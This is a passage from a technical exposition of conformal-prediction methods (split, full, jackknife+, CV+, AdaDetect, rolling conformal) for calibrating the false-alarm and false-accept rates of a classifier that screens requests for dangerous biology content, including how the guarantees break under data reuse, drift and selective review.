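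The evidence therefore supports simple tuning on the calibration set at targets near 10 percent, but not at the much lower targets needed to screen for dangerous requests. The experiments also do not show what happens when a developer chooses among a hundred prompts or a hundred separately trained classifiers, which can differ from each other much more than two settings of the same score do.

### Correcting for a list fixed in advance

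If the developer lists her candidates before she scores the calibration requests, she can choose freely among them and keep a high-confidence guarantee. She applies the umbrella algorithm to each of the $M$ candidates, but allows each one a failure probability of $\delta/M$ instead of $\delta$. If $R_m$ is the true false-alarm rate of candidate $m$ at its own threshold, then

$$P(\text{at least one } R_m > \alpha) \le \sum_{m=1}^{M} P(R_m > \alpha) \le M \cdot \frac{\delta}{M} = \delta.$$

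With probability at least $1-\delta$, all $M$ thresholds meet the false-alarm target, so whichever classifier a developer picks meets it too. She may pick the one that catches the largest share of harmful requests or the one that is cheapest to run, and she may switch to another on the list later. The guarantee holds however the candidates' errors depend on one another.

The minimum number of calibration cases rises slowly with the number of candidates, $M$, because it depends on the logarithm of $\delta/M$. For a target of 1 percent and $\delta$ of 5 percent, it rises from 299 for one candidate to 757 for 100. To limit false accepts to 5 percent at the same $\delta$, the developer would need 59 harmful requests for one candidate and 149 for 100.

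The correction makes the threshold stricter. With 1,000 calibration requests and 100 candidates, the developer must use the second-highest score instead of the fifth-highest, which lowers each candidate's average false-alarm rate from 0.5 to 0.2 percent. In the artificial example with normal scores, this raises the share of harmful requests missed from 72 to 81 percent. The search is then worthwhile only if it finds a classifier whose mean scores for the two classes are more than 2.3 standard deviations apart, instead of 2. With 10,000 calibration requests, the share missed rises only from 65 to 68 percent.

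The list must include every candidate that the developer scores on the calibration set, including those she discards. The guarantee does not cover a classifier that she designs after seeing the results, and it does not limit false accepts. If she chose a classifier because it caught the most harmful requests in a sample, its catch rate on that sample is probably higher than its true rate, and she needs fresh harmful requests to measure the true rate.

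The correction can also cover continuous tuning, because a computer stores each parameter with limited precision. Two parameters stored in 16 bits each can take $2^{32}$ combinations of values, or about 4.3 billion candidates. Correcting for all of them at a 1 percent target requires about 2,500 calibration requests, because the number required grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. But a probe with 4,096 weights and a constant, also stored in 16 bits each, requires at least about 4.5 million. The correction is therefore practical for tuning a few numbers but not for training a classifier.

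### Splitting again

The simplest alternative is to choose the classifier on a separate validation set and use the calibration set only to set the threshold. *SpeedCP* (Liu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) does this for a conformal method with two settings.

Splitting again often gives a less strict threshold than the correction. Suppose the developer chooses among her 100 candidates using 500 of the 1,000 harmless requests and calibrates the winner on the other 500. For a 1 percent target with 95 percent confidence, she can set the threshold at the second-highest of the 500 scores, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, compared with 0.2 percent under the correction. In the artificial example, the split misses 74 percent of harmful requests and the correction misses 81 percent.

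Splitting leaves fewer requests for comparing the candidates, though, so she is more likely to choose a worse one. With 10,000 requests, the correction lets her use all of them for the comparison and gives an average false-alarm rate of 0.69 percent. She could get the same rate by calibrating a single winner on about 2,600 requests, which would leave about 7,400 for choosing it. With as many as 100 candidates, splitting is usually the better plan. The correction is more useful if she has a short list, may want to switch classifiers later, or has already scored every candidate on the whole calibration set.

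### Including the new case in the choice

Some newer methods use all the data both to choose a model and to calibrate it, and keep an average guarantee. They treat the new case like a calibration case when choosing the model. Liang, Zhou and Sesia (2023) developed such a method for neural networks in *Conformal inference is (almost) free for neural networks trained with early stopping*. Training a network for too long can make it overfit, so developers often use early stopping, which means saving a version after each pass through the training data and choosing the one that does best on held-out cases.

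In the biology screen, the method would provisionally label each new request harmless and add it to the calibration requests. It would then choose the saved version with the lowest prediction error on the enlarged set, score every request with that version and rank the new request among them. The choice does not depend on the order of the requests, so if the new request really is harmless, its score is exchangeable with the others and the usual rank argument applies. Liang, Zhou and Sesia describe the guarantee as exact and say that it needs no additional split.

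The system may choose different versions for different requests, so it has to keep several available. A developer who wants one fixed classifier with a high-confidence guarantee can instead use the correction for a list, if the calibration requests were not used to train the saved versions. With 50 versions, a target of 1 percent and $\delta$ at 5 percent, she needs at least 688 calibration requests.

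Liang, Zhu and Barber's method, ModSel-CP, uses the same idea to choose the model with the narrowest prediction intervals. They show that in most regression problems the system only has to consider the models that could be chosen once it includes the new case. The table compares ModSel-CP with three alternatives. One of these, a correction by Yang and Kuchibhotla, chooses and calibrates on the same cases but sets a higher target coverage, using a bound similar to the one for $M$ candidates. Each cell gives the coverage in percent, for a target of 90, and then the average interval width relative to that of the best single model.

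| Method | Simulation: 100 models, 100 cases | Simulation: 200 models, 50 cases | Protein data: 400 models, 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and calibrate on the same cases | 84.9 / 0.92 | 81.1 / 0.85 | 88.1 / 0.97 |
| Split the cases in half | 90.9 / 1.09 | 92.0 / 1.19 | 90.2 / 1.03 |
| ModSel-CP | 90.2 / 1.07 | 89.9 / 1.07 | 89.9 / 1.01 |
| Yang and Kuchibhotla's correction | 100 / infinite | 100 / infinite | 99.2 / 1.41 |

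ModSel-CP's advantage over splitting is largest with 50 cases and small with 500. Selection bias on the protein data was mild, about 2 points, even with 400 models. Many of them were random forests that differed only in their settings, so they probably made similar errors.

Choosing a different model for each new case is riskier when the choice depends on the models' outputs for that case. Suppose 100 classifiers each flag a different 1 percent of harmless requests, so that exactly one classifier flags each harmless request. Each classifier has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, but a system that always followed the classifier with the highest alarm score would flag every harmless request. The correction for a list of models does not prevent this, because it covers only a choice that the developer makes once for all traffic.

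*Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei et al., 2025) studies this problem when the aim is to pick the smallest of $K$ conformal sets for each new case. If the choice is unrestricted, each set needs an error rate of at most $\alpha/K$, where $\alpha$ is the target error rate. For 100 classifiers and a 1 percent target, that is 0.01 percent each, which requires at least 9,999 calibration cases.

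They reduce this penalty by choosing partly at random, so that the choice depends less on the sizes of the sets. If each set has an error rate of at most $\alpha$, and no set's probability of being chosen exceeds $e^\eta$ times a value fixed in advance, the chosen set's error rate is at most $\alpha e^\eta$. With 100 sets, equal starting probabilities and $e^\eta = 2$, the best strategy is to pick at random among the 50 smallest. Each set then needs an error rate of half the target instead of a hundredth, but the system often uses a set that is far from the smallest.

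## Methods that reuse data and keep a guarantee

A developer can train a classifier on her calibration requests and still limit false alarms, provided the procedure treats those requests and each new one alike. ModSel-CP relies on this principle when it chooses a model, and the principle covers training as well. Every score must have the form

$$S_j = s\big(Z_j;\ \{Z_1, \dots, Z_{n+1}\}\big), \qquad j = 1, \dots, n+1,$$

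where the braces contain all the requests, including the new one, without their order. Swapping two requests then only swaps their scores, as with a frozen classifier, so the usual rank argument applies.

The condition also covers steps that few people would call training. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, give an astronomy example in which the aim is to find stars whose brightness varies. One method scores each star by its distance from the average of known non-variable stars, then calibrates on those same stars. This method has no guarantee because each known star contributed to the average and the new star did not. The effect would be tiny with thousands of stars, but it could be serious with a small calibration set and many features.

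### Repairing the nearest-neighbour score

The nearest-neighbour score flagged every new request because each calibration request was its own nearest neighbour. The developer can repair it by measuring each request's distance to the nearest other request, with the new one included in the collection:

$$S_j = \min_{i \ne j} \mathrm{dist}(Z_i, Z_j).$$

Suppose four harmless requests lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 3 and 7, and a new request arrives at 12. The distances from each request to its nearest neighbor are 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the new request has the largest. If the new request is harmless, the chance that its distance is the largest is at most one in five, so a screen with a false-alarm target of 20 percent can flag it.

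A new request can lower the scores of old ones. If it had arrived at 9, the score of the request at 7 would have fallen from 4 to 2. This never changes the decision, because an old request's distance to the new one is never smaller than the new request's own score. Any old score that was at least as high as the new request's score therefore stays at least as high.

The developer can therefore calculate the distances among her own requests once and keep the threshold. With 1,000 harmless requests and a target of 1 percent, she uses the tenth-highest distance as the threshold. All 1,000 requests serve as both examples and calibration data, and the average false-alarm rate is at most 1 percent. The binomial formula for a high-confidence guarantee does not apply, because the distances are not independent.

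### Full conformal prediction

Full conformal prediction extends this idea to any learned classifier. To decide about one new request, the system takes these steps:

1. Label the new request harmless for the time being and add it to the $n$ known harmless requests.
2. Train a classifier from scratch on these $n + 1$ requests and all the harmful ones.
3. Score the $n + 1$ requests with that classifier.
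4. Calculate the new request's p-value from its rank, and flag it if the p-value is at most $\alpha$.

If the new request is harmless, training treated it the same way as the other $n$, so the system flags it with probability at most $\alpha$. If it is harmful, the provisional label is wrong, but the limit on false alarms covers only harmless requests. Training must ignore the order of the requests or shuffle them at random. The developer cannot save time by training on the old requests first and adding the new one at the end, because the new request would then influence the classifier differently from the others.

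In the mean-difference example, with 500 requests per class and 4,096 features, a threshold set on the training data for a 1 percent target gave 24 percent false alarms. By the same approximation, full conformal prediction gives 1 percent false alarms and misses 71 percent of harmful requests, the same share as a threshold set on extra held-out requests. If the developer had to hold out 250 of her 500 harmless requests for calibration, the screen would miss 78 percent.

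The drawback is the amount of computation. A screen that handles 50,000 requests a day would have to retrain its model 50,000 times a day. Regression requires even more, because the method must retrain for every candidate value of every new case. Barber and colleagues say this takes too much computation to be practical outside special cases such as linear and ridge regression, where algebra can replace the retraining.

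A classifier that memorizes its examples also becomes useless under full conformal prediction. The least-squares fit described earlier gave every harmless training request a score of exactly 0. Full conformal prediction includes the new request in the fit, so that request also scores 0 and ties with all the others. Its p-value is therefore 1, and the system never flags anything. Barber and colleagues note an equivalent result in their regression simulation, where the intervals are infinitely long when there are more features than cases.

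### Scoring each case with a model that did not see it

Another approach takes less computation and scores each calibration case with a model that was not trained on it. In the plain jackknife, the developer trains $n$ classifiers, each leaving out a different one of the $n$ harmless requests, and uses each classifier to score the request it left out. She sets the threshold from these scores and deploys a classifier trained on all $n$ requests. Plain cross-validation does the same with $K$ groups, called folds, and needs only $K$ trainings plus the final one.

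The jackknife often works well. In the mean-difference example with 500 requests per class, it would reduce the false-alarm rate from 24 percent to about 1 percent. But it still treats calibration requests and new requests slightly differently, because the deployed classifier has trained on one more harmless request than the classifiers that produced the calibration scores.

Barber and colleagues use this difference to build a counterexample. Adapted to the screen, their algorithm scores a request 0 if it trained on that request and $n$ otherwise, where $n$ is the number of harmless training requests. With 1,000 requests, each leave-one-out model trains on 999, so every calibration score is 999. The deployed classifier trains on all 1,000 and gives every new request a score of 1,000, so it flags them all. Plain five-fold cross-validation fails in the same way, because each model trains on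 800 requests and every calibration score is 800. In their regression version, the true value is always 0 and the interval runs from 1 to $2n - 1$, so coverage is zero.

A less contrived classifier could have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a developer scores each request by the sum of its distances to all the harmless training requests. With five folds, each calibration score is the sum of 800 distances and each new score is the sum of 1,000, so new scores are about 25 percent higher and the screen flags far too many requests. Using the average distance instead of the sum would correct this.

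Even with ordinary least squares, the plain jackknife's coverage fell to about 50 percent in the simulation by Barber and colleagues, against a target of 90 percent. This happened when there were as many features as training cases, a point at which removing one case greatly changes the fitted model.

Cross-conformal prediction, which Vovk proposed, removes the inequality by never comparing scores from different models. Let $f_{-k(i)}$ be the classifier trained without the fold that contains request $i$. The new request gets a score from each of the $K$ classifiers, and its p-value is

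$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : f_{-k(i)}(X_i) \ge f_{-k(i)}(X_{n+1})\}}{n+1}.$$

In each comparison, the same classifier scores both requests and has trained on neither. CV+, by Barber and colleagues, is a closely related method for regression that always returns a single interval, and jackknife+ is CV+ with one case per fold. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) describes the change from the plain jackknife to jackknife+ as restoring symmetry. In the simulation with 100 cases and 100 features, jackknife+ kept its coverage at 90 percent, with intervals only slightly wider than the jackknife's.

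### Why the worst case is twice the target

Jackknife+ guarantees an average error rate of at most $2\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the target, so the bound for a 5 percent target is 10 percent. The proof treats comparisons between requests as a tournament. With 99 harmless calibration requests and one new harmless request, every pair among the 100 plays a match. Each pair is scored by a hypothetical classifier trained without those two requests, and the request with the higher score wins.

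1. The system flags the new request only if it fails to win at most 4 of its 99 matches, because its p-value must be at most 5 in 100.
2. Let $s$ be the number of requests among the 100 with a record that good. They play $s(s-1)/2$ matches among themselves, and in each match at least one of the two fails to win.
3. Each of the $s$ requests fails to win at most 4 matches, so $s(s-1)/2 \le 4s$, which means that $s$ is at most 9.
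4. Since the requests are exchangeable, the new one has at most a 9 percent chance of being among them.

In general $s$ is less than $2\alpha(n+1)$, which gives the limit of $2\alpha$. If one classifier scored all 100 requests, the scores would form a single ranking, and at most 5 requests could beat 95 or more of the others. With a different classifier for each pair, request A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. Nine requests could then reach 95 wins if each beat the 91 others and won four of its eight matches within the group.

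Barber and colleagues show that the factor of two cannot be removed without further assumptions. In their example, a fraction of about $2\alpha$ of the cases are hard to predict. The model's errors on these cases depend on a product of random signs, one from each training case, so leaving out a single case can reverse them. Every hard case then has a larger error than all the easy cases and about half of the hard ones, which puts it outside its interval. The error rate approaches $2\alpha$ as the data set grows.

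With $K$ folds of equal size, the limit is slightly weaker. It is $2\alpha$ plus the smaller of

$$\frac{2(K-1)}{n+K} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{n-K}{n(K+1)}.$$

For 1,000 harmless requests and a target of 1 percent, this gives 2.8 percent with five folds, 5.7 percent with 20 folds and 2 percent when every request is its own fold. At a target of 10 percent, the extra term would hardly matter.

The actual error is usually much closer to the target. In Barber and colleagues' tests on real data, both the jackknife and jackknife+ had coverage extremely close to the intended 90 percent. Split conformal prediction gave intervals that were sometimes about as wide as theirs and sometimes much wider.

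They also give a method, jackknife-minmax, that guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$. For a screen, it sets the threshold from the leave-one-out scores and flags a new request only if all $n$ classifiers score it above that threshold. In their experiments it was generally too cautious.

### Algorithmic stability

The counterexamples all involve algorithms whose output changes sharply when one training case is added or removed. An algorithm is stable if this rarely happens. Barber and colleagues call it $(\epsilon, \nu)$ out-of-sample stable if

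$$P\big(|\hat\mu(X_{n+1}) - \hat\mu_{-i}(X_{n+1})| \le \epsilon\big) \ge 1 - \nu,$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the model trained on all $n$ cases and $\hat\mu_{-i}$ is the model trained without case $i$. If this holds, a jackknife interval widened by $\epsilon$ on each side has an error rate of at most $\alpha + 2\sqrt{\nu}$. A jackknife+ interval widened by $2\epsilon$ has an error rate of at most $\alpha + 4\sqrt{\nu}$, so the factor of two disappears. *Uncertainty quantification via cross-validation and its variants under algorithmic stability* (2023) proves that the two methods become equivalent in large samples.

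For example, if a model predicts the average outcome of the $q$ nearest training cases, removing a case changes the prediction only if it is one of those $q$. The model is therefore stable with $\epsilon = 0$ and $\nu = q/n$, whatever the data. But the limit this gives is weak at low targets. With 1,000 cases and five neighbours, it allows the jackknife's error rate to exceed the target by up to 14 percentage points.

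Setting a threshold on training data requires a different property, which Barber and colleagues call in-sample stability. The model's output on a training case must barely change when that case is removed from the training data. For the mean-difference classifier with 500 requests per class, removing one harmless request changes the score of a fresh request by about 0.03 standard deviations but raises the removed request's own score by about 1.6 standard deviations. The plain jackknife therefore works for this classifier, while a threshold set on its training scores fails badly.

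Stability is hard to establish for a neural network. Liang and Barber (2025) say in *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* that ridge regression and bagging, which averages models trained on random samples of the data, are stable by construction, but that most modern algorithms are too complex to analyse. They also cite a proof that, without assumptions, no test for stability can do much better than guessing.

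### High-confidence guarantees

All the limits so far are averages over data sets. Bian and Barber (2023), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, asked which methods also limit the error for the data set that a developer actually has. Split conformal prediction does. So does CV+, for which they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error rate} \le 2\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(K/\delta)}{n/K}}.$$

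When a model is trained without a fold, its scores for the cases in that fold are independent, so the scores in a large fold reliably indicate how future scores will be distributed. This argument fails for jackknife+ because every case is used to train the models that score all the others.

For full conformal prediction and jackknife+, Bian and Barber prove that no such guarantee is possible without further assumptions. They construct algorithms for which a fraction of nearly $\alpha$ of large data sets give an error rate close to 100 percent and the rest give almost no errors, so the average is still $\alpha$. With such an algorithm in the biology screen, about one in a hundred developers with a 1 percent target would deploy a system that flagged nearly everything. The algorithms, which Bian and Barber call extremely unrealistic, assign each training case a number, add the numbers modulo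 a fixed value, and fail on all new cases if the result falls in a certain range.

They therefore also ran a more ordinary simulation, with 500 training cases, a target error rate of 10 percent and ridge regression with almost no penalty. They drew 200 data sets each with 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 features. With 500 features, as many as there were training cases, the error rates of full conformal prediction and jackknife+ varied widely and were well above 10 percent in a large share of trials. With 125, 250 or 1,000 features, they stayed close to 10 percent. The error rates of split conformal prediction were close to the target at every number of features, and those of CV+ with 20 folds were near or below it, with CV+ very conservative at 500 features.

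Liang and Barber later proved that stability restores the high-confidence guarantee for full conformal prediction and jackknife+. Their condition concerns the addition of several cases at once. It requires the average change in prediction,

$$E\,|\hat\mu_n(X) - \hat\mu_{n+m}(X)|,$$

to be small when $m$ cases join the original $n$, where $m$ is large but may be much smaller than $n$. The limitation still matters to people who choose between these methods. *PRESCCO* (2026), which builds prediction intervals for patients when one input is only partly observed, expects the width of jackknife+ intervals to vary widely.

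The guarantee for CV+ is also too weak for a strict screen. With 1,000 harmless requests, five folds, a target of 1 percent and $\delta$ at 5 percent, the bound on the false-alarm rate is about 23 percent. Reducing the second term of the bound to one percentage point would take about 460,000 harmless requests.

A developer can get a sharper limit by combining the folds with the umbrella algorithm. She trains five classifiers, each without one fold, and sets each one's threshold on the fold it did not see, allowing a failure probability of $\delta/5$. The system flags a request only if all five classifiers do. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every threshold meets the target, in which case the combined system does too. At a target of 1 percent and $\delta$ of 5 percent, this takes 459 harmless requests per fold, or 2,295 in all, and every request helps to train four of the classifiers.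 However, a harmful request gets through if even one classifier fails to flag it.

### Training on calibration and test cases together

Marandon and colleagues propose AdaDetect, a method that trains on both the calibration cases and the unlabelled cases it has to judge, without distinguishing between them. It judges new cases as a batch. For example, a developer with 5,000 known harmless requests could use it to judge 1,000 new ones together.

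1. She divides the harmless requests at random into 4,000 for training and 1,000 for calibration.
2. She mixes the 1,000 calibration requests with the 1,000 new ones.
3. She trains a classifier to distinguish the 4,000 from the mixed 2,000.
4. She scores the mixed requests and gives each new one a p-value from its rank among the calibration scores.

The mixture contains harmful requests and the 4,000 requests do not, so a good classifier gives harmful requests higher scores, even though nobody has labelled any. Reordering the mixture does not change the classifier, so it treats a harmless new request and a calibration request the same way. Marandon and colleagues prove that the two requests' scores are therefore exchangeable. If the developer flags every request with a p-value of at most 1 percent, the average false-alarm rate is at most 1 percent.

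The paper instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of flagged cases that are false alarms. It uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which finds the largest number $j$ such that $j$ of the $m$ new cases have p-values of at most $\alpha j/m$, and flags those $j$.

Marandon and colleagues tested AdaDetect on six data sets, with the numbers of cases given above. In each batch, 10 percent of the cases were unusual, and the limit on the false discovery rate was 10 percent. Every version stayed within the limit. The next table shows the share of unusual cases found by the version based on random forests and by the better of two methods that learn only from normal cases.

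| Data | Learning from normal cases only | AdaDetect with random forests |
|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle sensors | 45% | 99% |
| Credit card fraud | 39% | 85% |
| Network intrusions | 56% | 99% |
| Mammography | 5% | 48% |
| Musk molecules | 0% | 4% |
| Handwritten digits | 0% | 3% |

On the digits, AdaDetect found 93 percent of the unusual cases using a neural network designed for images. The gains are large, but the comparison does not include a classifier trained on labelled unusual cases. A developer with known harmful requests would have such cases.

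Rare cases are harder to flag. With 1,000 new requests, 1,000 calibration requests and a limit of 10 percent, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.1 percent, so the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can flag either nothing or at least ten requests. If only 1 percent of the batch is harmful, the screen can flag exactly those ten requests only if they all score higher than every calibration request. To be able to flag just one request, the developer would need about 10,000 calibration requests. Marandon and colleagues add that simpler methods trained on normal cases may do better when unusual cases are very sparse. They also warn that a researcher could repeat the random division and report the best result.

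AdaDetect does not suit a classifier that the developer must freeze before deployment, because it needs a new training run for each batch, and users would have to wait for the batch to fill. If she reused Monday's classifier and threshold on Tuesday's requests, the guarantee would no longer apply, because the calibration requests were part of the training and Tuesday's were not. Training pushed the calibration scores up, so the screen would probably raise fewer false alarms, but it would miss more harmful requests. She could instead freeze Monday's classifier and set a new threshold on fresh harmless requests, which is ordinary split conformal prediction.

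### Choosing a method for a frozen screen

The table compares the methods that use $n$ harmless requests to limit false alarms. "Stability" means the limit holds approximately if the algorithm is stable.

| Method | Harmless requests each model trains on | Trainings | Limit on average rate | High-confidence limit | What the developer deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | The training part | 1 | $\alpha$ | Yes | One model, one threshold |
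| Full conformal | All, plus the new one | One per new request | $\alpha$ | With stability | Nothing fixed |
| Plain jackknife | All but one; all for the final model | $n+1$ | None; $\alpha$ with stability | With stability, in large samples | One model, one threshold |
| Jackknife+ | All but one | $n$ | $2\alpha$ | With stability | $n$ models |
| Cross-conformal or CV+ | All but one fold | $K$ | $2\alpha$ plus at most $\sqrt{2/n}$ | $2\alpha$ plus a larger term (CV+) | $K$ models |
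| AdaDetect | Part, plus an unlabelled mixture | One per batch | $\alpha$ | None given | Nothing fixed |

The number of training runs matters less for simple models. For least squares and ridge regression, a formula gives the leave-one-out errors from a single fit. For a random forest, the developer can score each case using only the trees that were not trained on it.

Harmless requests are plentiful, so for false alarms she usually has enough to split between training and calibration. Reuse is more attractive for false accepts, which are calibrated on the scarcer harmful requests. In the mean-difference example with 50,000 harmless requests, 500 harmful ones and a false-accept rate of 5 percent, the screen flags 45 percent of harmless requests if she trains on half of the harmful requests and calibrates on the rest. With the plain jackknife, it flags 30 percent.

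But a smaller calibration set gives most of the same benefit. If she holds back only 59 harmful requests, the screen flags 32 percent of harmless requests. The true false-accept rate has a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for the jackknife if the classifier is stable. She cannot test for stability, however, so she would need fresh harmful requests to show that the jackknife's threshold works. She would need at least 59, as many as she would have held back, to show with 95 percent confidence that the screen passes at most 5 percent of harmful requests.

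## Models that keep changing and calibration sets used repeatedly

Developers usually keep changing a screen after they build it. Suppose the developer retrains hers every month on the previous month's requests. Each time, she sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score among the same 1,000 harmless calibration requests, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

Twelve classifiers can share one calibration set and keep the average guarantee, as long as neither the calibration requests nor any results from them influence the training. The calibration requests are then like new requests to each month's classifier, so its average false-alarm rate is at most 1 percent. The high-confidence guarantee needs a correction. With the threshold at the fifth-highest score, each classifier has a 2.9 percent chance of exceeding the target, so the chance that at least one of the twelve does could be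 as high as 34 percent. To be 95 percent confident that all twelve meet the target, she can apply the correction for a list of candidates and use the third-highest score. This lowers the average false-alarm rate from 0.5 to 0.3 percent.

It is hard to keep a calibration set isolated for a whole year. Calibration requests may end up in the training data, the developer may adjust her classifiers in response to the monthly results, and reviewers may label only the requests that the screen flags. These problems have different effects and need different remedies.

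### Calibration requests that enter training

Because false alarms are useful training examples, the developer may add the calibration requests that score above the threshold to next month's training data, labelled as harmless. There are nine in the first month. Suppose retraining pushes those nine below the threshold and leaves the ranking of all other requests unchanged. The threshold, which she sets at the tenth-highest score, is now the score of the request that originally ranked 19th, and the average false-alarm rate is 1.9 percent. If she does this every month, by the twelfth month the threshold is the score of the request that originally ranked 109th, and the rate is 10.9 percent. Each time she checks, she still finds nine flags in 1,000 requests.

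Only 99 calibration requests have leaked by then. The bound by Adame and colleagues for leaked cases would cap the rate at 1.1 percent, but it assumes that the remaining calibration cases still resemble future ones. The developer broke that assumption by removing the highest-scoring requests. A real classifier would also learn to give lower scores to fresh requests that resemble the nine, so the actual increase would probably be smaller.

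### Scoring each case before training on it

A case can serve for both calibration and training if the developer scores it first and trains on it afterwards. Cheng, Liang and Barber (2026), in *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training*, turned this idea into a method with a guarantee in September 2026. Let $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ be the harmless requests in order of arrival, and let $s_i$ be the score from the classifier in use just before $Z_i$ arrived, which may depend on $Z_1, \dots, Z_{i-1}$ in any way. The rolling conformal set is

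$$\mathcal{C}_n = \Big\{ z : \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{ s_i(z) > s_i(Z_i) \} < (1-\alpha)(n+1) \Big\},$$

and the system flags a new request that falls outside it. With 999 harmless requests and a target of 1 percent, this means flagging a request that outscores at least 990 of the old ones.

The system compares a new request with each old request using the classifier that was in use when the old request arrived. In the monthly example, it compares the new request with January's requests using the January classifier, with February's using the February classifier, and so on. The developer must therefore save every version of the classifier and score each new request with all of them.

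The average false-alarm rate is less than $2\alpha$, the same factor of two as for jackknife+. The proof for 999 requests and a 1 percent target takes four steps if the requests are independent and no scores are tied.

1. For each old request, consider the share of harmless traffic that outscores it under the classifier of its time. That classifier had not trained on the request, so the share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever happened earlier. The 999 shares are therefore independent uniform numbers.
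2. Take the 19 old requests with the smallest shares, which are the hardest to outscore. The $j$-th smallest share is $j/1{,}000$ on average, so a new harmless request outscores $(1 + 2 + \dots + 19)/1{,}000 = 0.19$ of these 19 on average.
3. The system flags the new request only if it fails to outscore at most 9 of the 999. It must then outscore at least 10 of the 19.
4. A count that averages 0.19 can reach 10 with probability at most $0.19/10$, by Markov's inequality. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most 1.9 percent.

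Cheng and colleagues use a different argument for exchangeable requests that are not independent, and reach the same limit.

They also show that the factor of two cannot be removed without further assumptions. Suppose that odd-numbered and even-numbered classifiers rank the top 1.98 percent of harmless requests in opposite orders. If 0.2 percent of harmless requests score higher than a given request in this group under one ranking, 1.78 percent score higher under the other. The average is 0.99 percent for every request in the group, so in a long stream the system flags the whole group, which is 1.98 percent of harmless requests, although the target is 1 percent.

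Such flip-flopping is unlikely if the classifier settles down. Suppose that from the $m$-th request onwards, the classifiers agree with one fixed ranking on all but a fraction $\nu$ of pairs of requests. Cheng and colleagues prove that the average error rate is then at most

$$\alpha \cdot \frac{n+1}{n-m+2} + 2\sqrt{\nu}.$$

If the classifier settles after the first 1,000 of 10,000 requests, the first term is 1.1 percent for a 1 percent target. But the second term stays within 0.1 percentage points only if the rankings disagree on at most one pair in four million. The high-confidence version without stability is even weaker at low targets. It adds $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/(\alpha^2(n+1))}$ to $2\alpha$. For the same 1 percent target at 95 percent confidence, reducing the added term to one percentage point would take about 600 million harmless requests.

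In experiments, the error rate was usually close to the target itself. For least-squares regression with 200 features, coverage over 100 simulated streams of 40,000 cases was very close to the intended level. In a second comparison, rolling intervals became substantially narrower than split conformal ones as the data accumulated, with similar coverage. A neural network trained in a single pass over 60,000 images of handwritten digits also had reasonable coverage, though this was only one training run. All these streams were exchangeable by design, and the error rates that Cheng and colleagues traced over time ranged from 5 to 40 percent. The experiments are therefore encouraging for changing models, but they provide little evidence about a 1 percent target or changing traffic.

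### Does a stream of harmless requests qualify?

The method lets the classifier change in any way, but it requires the harmless requests to be exchangeable. Real traffic changes with the seasons, new users and new laboratory software. If the requests are independent but their distribution drifts, the limit increases by twice the average total-variation distance between past traffic and today's. An average distance of one percentage point would raise the limit for a 1 percent target from 2 to 4 percent. The method gives old requests the same weight as recent ones, so a steady trend weakens the guarantee more than it would with a recent calibration set.

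The classifier can also change the requests it later receives. If it wrongly flags a virologist's request, she may reword her next one, so her later requests depend on earlier versions of the classifier.

For harmless requests, a simpler procedure often gives a stronger guarantee. The developer labels a random sample of this month's harmless traffic, uses it to set the threshold of a classifier trained on earlier months, and only then moves the sample to the training data. This is split conformal prediction with a new calibration set each month, so the limit is $\alpha$ instead of $2\alpha$. Rolling conformal prediction is more useful when cases are scarce, as harmful requests are. But people who send harmful requests can react to the screen, so a stream of these requests is unlikely to be exchangeable.

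### Labels for flagged requests only

Both procedures need labels for requests that the screen did not flag. Many operators send only flagged requests to reviewers, which distorts any calibration set they build from the reviewers' labels.

Suppose the screen has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and the developer builds a new calibration set from flagged requests that reviewers found harmless, all of which scored above the old threshold. If she sets the new threshold so that 1 percent of these requests exceed it, only about one in 10,000 of all harmless requests will exceed it, far below the 1 percent target. But in the artificial example with normally distributed scores, the new threshold also raises the share of harmful requests that the screen misses from 63 to 96 percent.

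Calibrating for false accepts using only the requests that the screen catches can make the screen look safer than it is. In the same example, the screen catches 37 percent of harmful requests, and reviewers never see the rest. If the developer sets a threshold that misses 5 percent of the caught ones, she may believe that her false-accept rate is 5 percent when it is 65 percent. If she repeats this every month, each update loses another 5 percent of the harmful requests that the screen still catches. After twelve updates, the screen misses 80 percent of harmful requests, though each calibration appeared to meet the target.

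The remedy is to review a random sample of the requests that the screen passes. If 500 of 50,000 daily requests are harmful, this screen misses about 314 of them. Reviewers who read one in 100 of the passed requests would read about 490 a day and find about three of the missed ones. Each one found represents about 100 missed requests, so the developer can weight it by 100. If harmful requests were ten times rarer, reviewers reading the same number would find a missed one about every three days.

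Online conformal methods face the same difficulty. They raise or lower the threshold after each error, so they can follow changing traffic. Cheng and colleagues note that these methods typically control the long-run share of errors instead of the error probability at a given time. To control false accepts this way, the system would have to learn which passed requests were harmful.

### Reusing the cases that survive an earlier test

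Some screens apply several tests in a row, and the developer may want to calibrate them all on the same requests. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which this is valid. Its main application is a supply chain in which each stock level must be high enough given the earlier ones. A comparable screen would run a fast classifier first and a slower one on the requests that the first passes, and the second threshold would have to suit those requests.

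When the scores are fixed in advance, reuse can be exactly valid, but only if the developer defines the survivors carefully. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the calibration cases are 40 random numbers between 0 and 1. The first test passes low numbers and the second passes high ones. Each should pass at least half of the numbers that reach it, so a new number should pass both at least a quarter of the time.

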